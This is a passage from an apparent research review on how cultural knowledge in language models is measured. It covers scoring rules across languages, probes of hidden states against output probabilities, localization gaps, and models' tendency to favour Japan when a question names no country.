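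The items a model got right varied more between languages than between wordings. The average correlation was 0.57 between two wordings in the same language and 0.29 between wordings in different languages. A model that couldn't read Finnish would also show a low correlation between Finnish and another language, because it would fail every Finnish question. But Tiny-Aya-Global, which was trained on most of the languages in the test, also had a lower correlation across languages (0.39) than within them (0.58).

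Counting an item as correct if the model passed in either language raised the average score from 26% to 34%. Some of this gain could come from asking ten questions instead of five, so the researchers compared the two-language version with ten English wordings for 12 of the models.

| Rule for counting an item as right | Ten English wordings | Five English and five in the other language |
|---|---|---|
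| At least one of the ten replies is right | 45% | 50% |
| At least three of five are right in either set | 23% | 28% |
| At least six of the ten are right | 17% | 13% |

Changing the language recovered about five points more than repeating the question in English. The first row also shows that a score depends heavily on the rule for combining replies. These models produced the expected name at least once for about half of the items, far more than count as correct under the usual majority rule.

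Not all of these successes are evidence of knowledge. A model could write up to 256 tokens, and a reply counted as correct if it contained the name anywhere, so a long reply that mentioned several gods had a better chance. The combined score also overstates what a user would get, because the researchers used the answer key to see whether either language had worked, whereas a user with two different answers wouldn't know which to believe.

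### A right answer on the wrong side of a threshold

Sometimes a model's output probabilities contain the right answer even though the model doesn't give it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case unrelated to culture. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed logically from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

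A linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states could nevertheless tell the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. Its AUC was 0.96, which means that if one picks a valid and an invalid conclusion at random, the classifier gives the valid one the higher score 96% of the time. A comparison based only on shared words reached 0.76. Villuri and colleagues then looked at the difference between the model's own scores for its two possible answers:

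m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The model answers "yes" whenever m is above zero. Without any classifier, m tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. But m was above zero for all of them, so the model answered "yes" every time.

The same thing could happen in a test of cultural knowledge. Suppose m is 5 for the statement "Ukko is a Finnish god" and 3 for "Ukko is a Japanese god". The model answers "yes" to both, so the knowledge appears to be missing. If the researcher raises the threshold from 0 to 4, both answers become correct. True-or-false tests such as the one in *CulturalBench* would be vulnerable to this problem.

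Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold in this way, which they chose using logical structures that were not in the test, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect, raising accuracy to 82%, mainly because they shifted the values of m back towards zero. In larger models, the hidden states had even less of an advantage over m. With 8 billion parameters, the classifier's AUC was 0.989 and that of m was 0.980.

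They use the comparison to distinguish three reasons for an uninformative answer. If m ranks the items well, the model's threshold is wrong. If only the classifier ranks them well, the information is in the hidden states but doesn't reach the output. If neither does, there is no sign that the model has worked out the answer. They found an example of the third case when the model had to track an ant's position along a path. On long paths, the AUC was 0.58 for the classifier and 0.54 for m, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

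This distinction also helps to interpret the mythology results. Gemma-4-31B scored 95% on the multiple-choice test, which uses the model's output probabilities, compared with 69% for the classifier. This model's output therefore does reflect the link between names and cultures when the names are in the question. The first explanation fits imperfectly, because a free answer involves choosing among all possible names and no single threshold could correct it. The second explanation doesn't fit, because it would require the classifier to find something that the output lacks.

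### Scoring the same answers twice

A fairer way to look for unspoken knowledge is to give both methods the same question and candidate answers. Gekhman and colleagues did this for facts in general, using the measure described earlier, the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher than a wrong one. According to Villuri and colleagues, scores from the hidden states did 40% better, in relative terms, than scores from the output probabilities. A gain of that size would, for example, raise the share of correctly ranked pairs from 50% to 70%.

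Both methods rank the same candidates, so the difference between recognition and recall can't explain such a gap. Both would have to rank Ukko above other names for the same question, so his role would matter as much as his culture.

The classifier may still pick up clues from the answers themselves. Villuri and colleagues tested models that wrote their own answers, and a program that used ten features of the visible text predicted which answers were right at least as well as classifiers on the hidden states did. A cultural version of the test would need a similar check, because spelling alone identified the culture of 60% of the mythological names. A classifier might learn to favour any answer that looks Finnish when the question is about Finland.

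### Questions that don't name a country

Some answers seem culturally wrong only because the model assumed a different country than the researcher intended. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) measured how much models improve when the prompt states the cultural context. They call this improvement the explicit-implicit localization gap, and it exceeded 10% in most models they tested.

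Suppose someone asks in Turkish what people usually have for breakfast, and the model describes cereal and toast. If it describes olives, cheese and tea once the prompt mentions Turkey, it already had the knowledge, since the prompt added only the country's name. The second answer is stronger evidence than a classifier's score, because the model itself produces it.

The gap also varies with what counts as a mistake. When a question names no country, its language may not identify one either, so an answer about another place may be reasonable. *Location Not Found* (2026), a benchmark of such questions in 12 languages, therefore collects answers for 49 regions. Spanish alone covers 20 countries. The benchmark's instructions give 18, 19 and 21 as answers to a question in English about the legal drinking age.

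A model may treat the language of a question as a stronger hint about culture than the user intended. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models draw on different cultural contexts in different languages, and that this changes their scores on tests of cultural knowledge. Steering experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the knowledge itself is less tied to a language, since the same steering vectors made answers more local across several languages and tasks. The more local answers were also less varied. For instance, a model might name the right country's food more often but keep naming the same few dishes.

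### Why Japan?

When a question doesn't specify a country, models favor some countries over others. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight leading models open questions on 66 cultural topics in 24 languages, without mentioning any place. GPT-4o-mini then identified the countries in the answers.

The models favoured countries where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, Japan was one of the most common answers in nearly every language. It came first in five of the eight models and tied for first in a sixth. The United States and India were also prominent. Answers covered a wider range of countries in languages with more text on the web (rank correlation 0.84).

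Earlier studies, including the one by Khanuja and colleagues, had mostly found a preference for Western countries. Both findings can be true, because a model may set an ordinary story in an American suburb but take its example of a tradition from Japan. Texts about Japanese customs may also be more likely to present them as distinctive, though Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't test this.

To find out when the preference arises, the researchers compared eight base models, which have had no instruction tuning, with their tuned versions in English. They measured how evenly each model's answers were spread over countries, with 1 meaning perfectly even. In seven of the eight pairs, the base model's answers were more even. For Llama-3.1-8B, the value fell from 0.78 to 0.66 after tuning, although the number of different countries rose from 109 to 174, because the tuned model concentrated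 more of its answers on a few countries.

The developers of the OLMo models also publish intermediate versions, so the change can be traced to a stage of training. In OLMo-2-7B, nearly all of it happened during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies. The value was 0.84 for the base model, 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.64 in the final version.

This suggests that the preference for Japan is mostly a habit in how the tuned models answer. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased what the base model knew about Egypt or Brazil, especially as the tuned models usually named more countries than the base models did. The comparison has a weakness, however. Base models can't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave both versions sentences to complete, which resembles the base models' training more than the tuned models'. They acknowledge that the two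 kinds of model differ in ways that could affect the results.

How often a model mentions a country is also a poor guide to how much the model knows about that country. A model may describe an Ethiopian wedding well when asked, even if it never brings up Ethiopia unprompted. It may also mention Japan often but repeat the same few facts. To find out how much a model knows, researchers would have to follow each open question with the same question about a named country and have people from that country check the answer.
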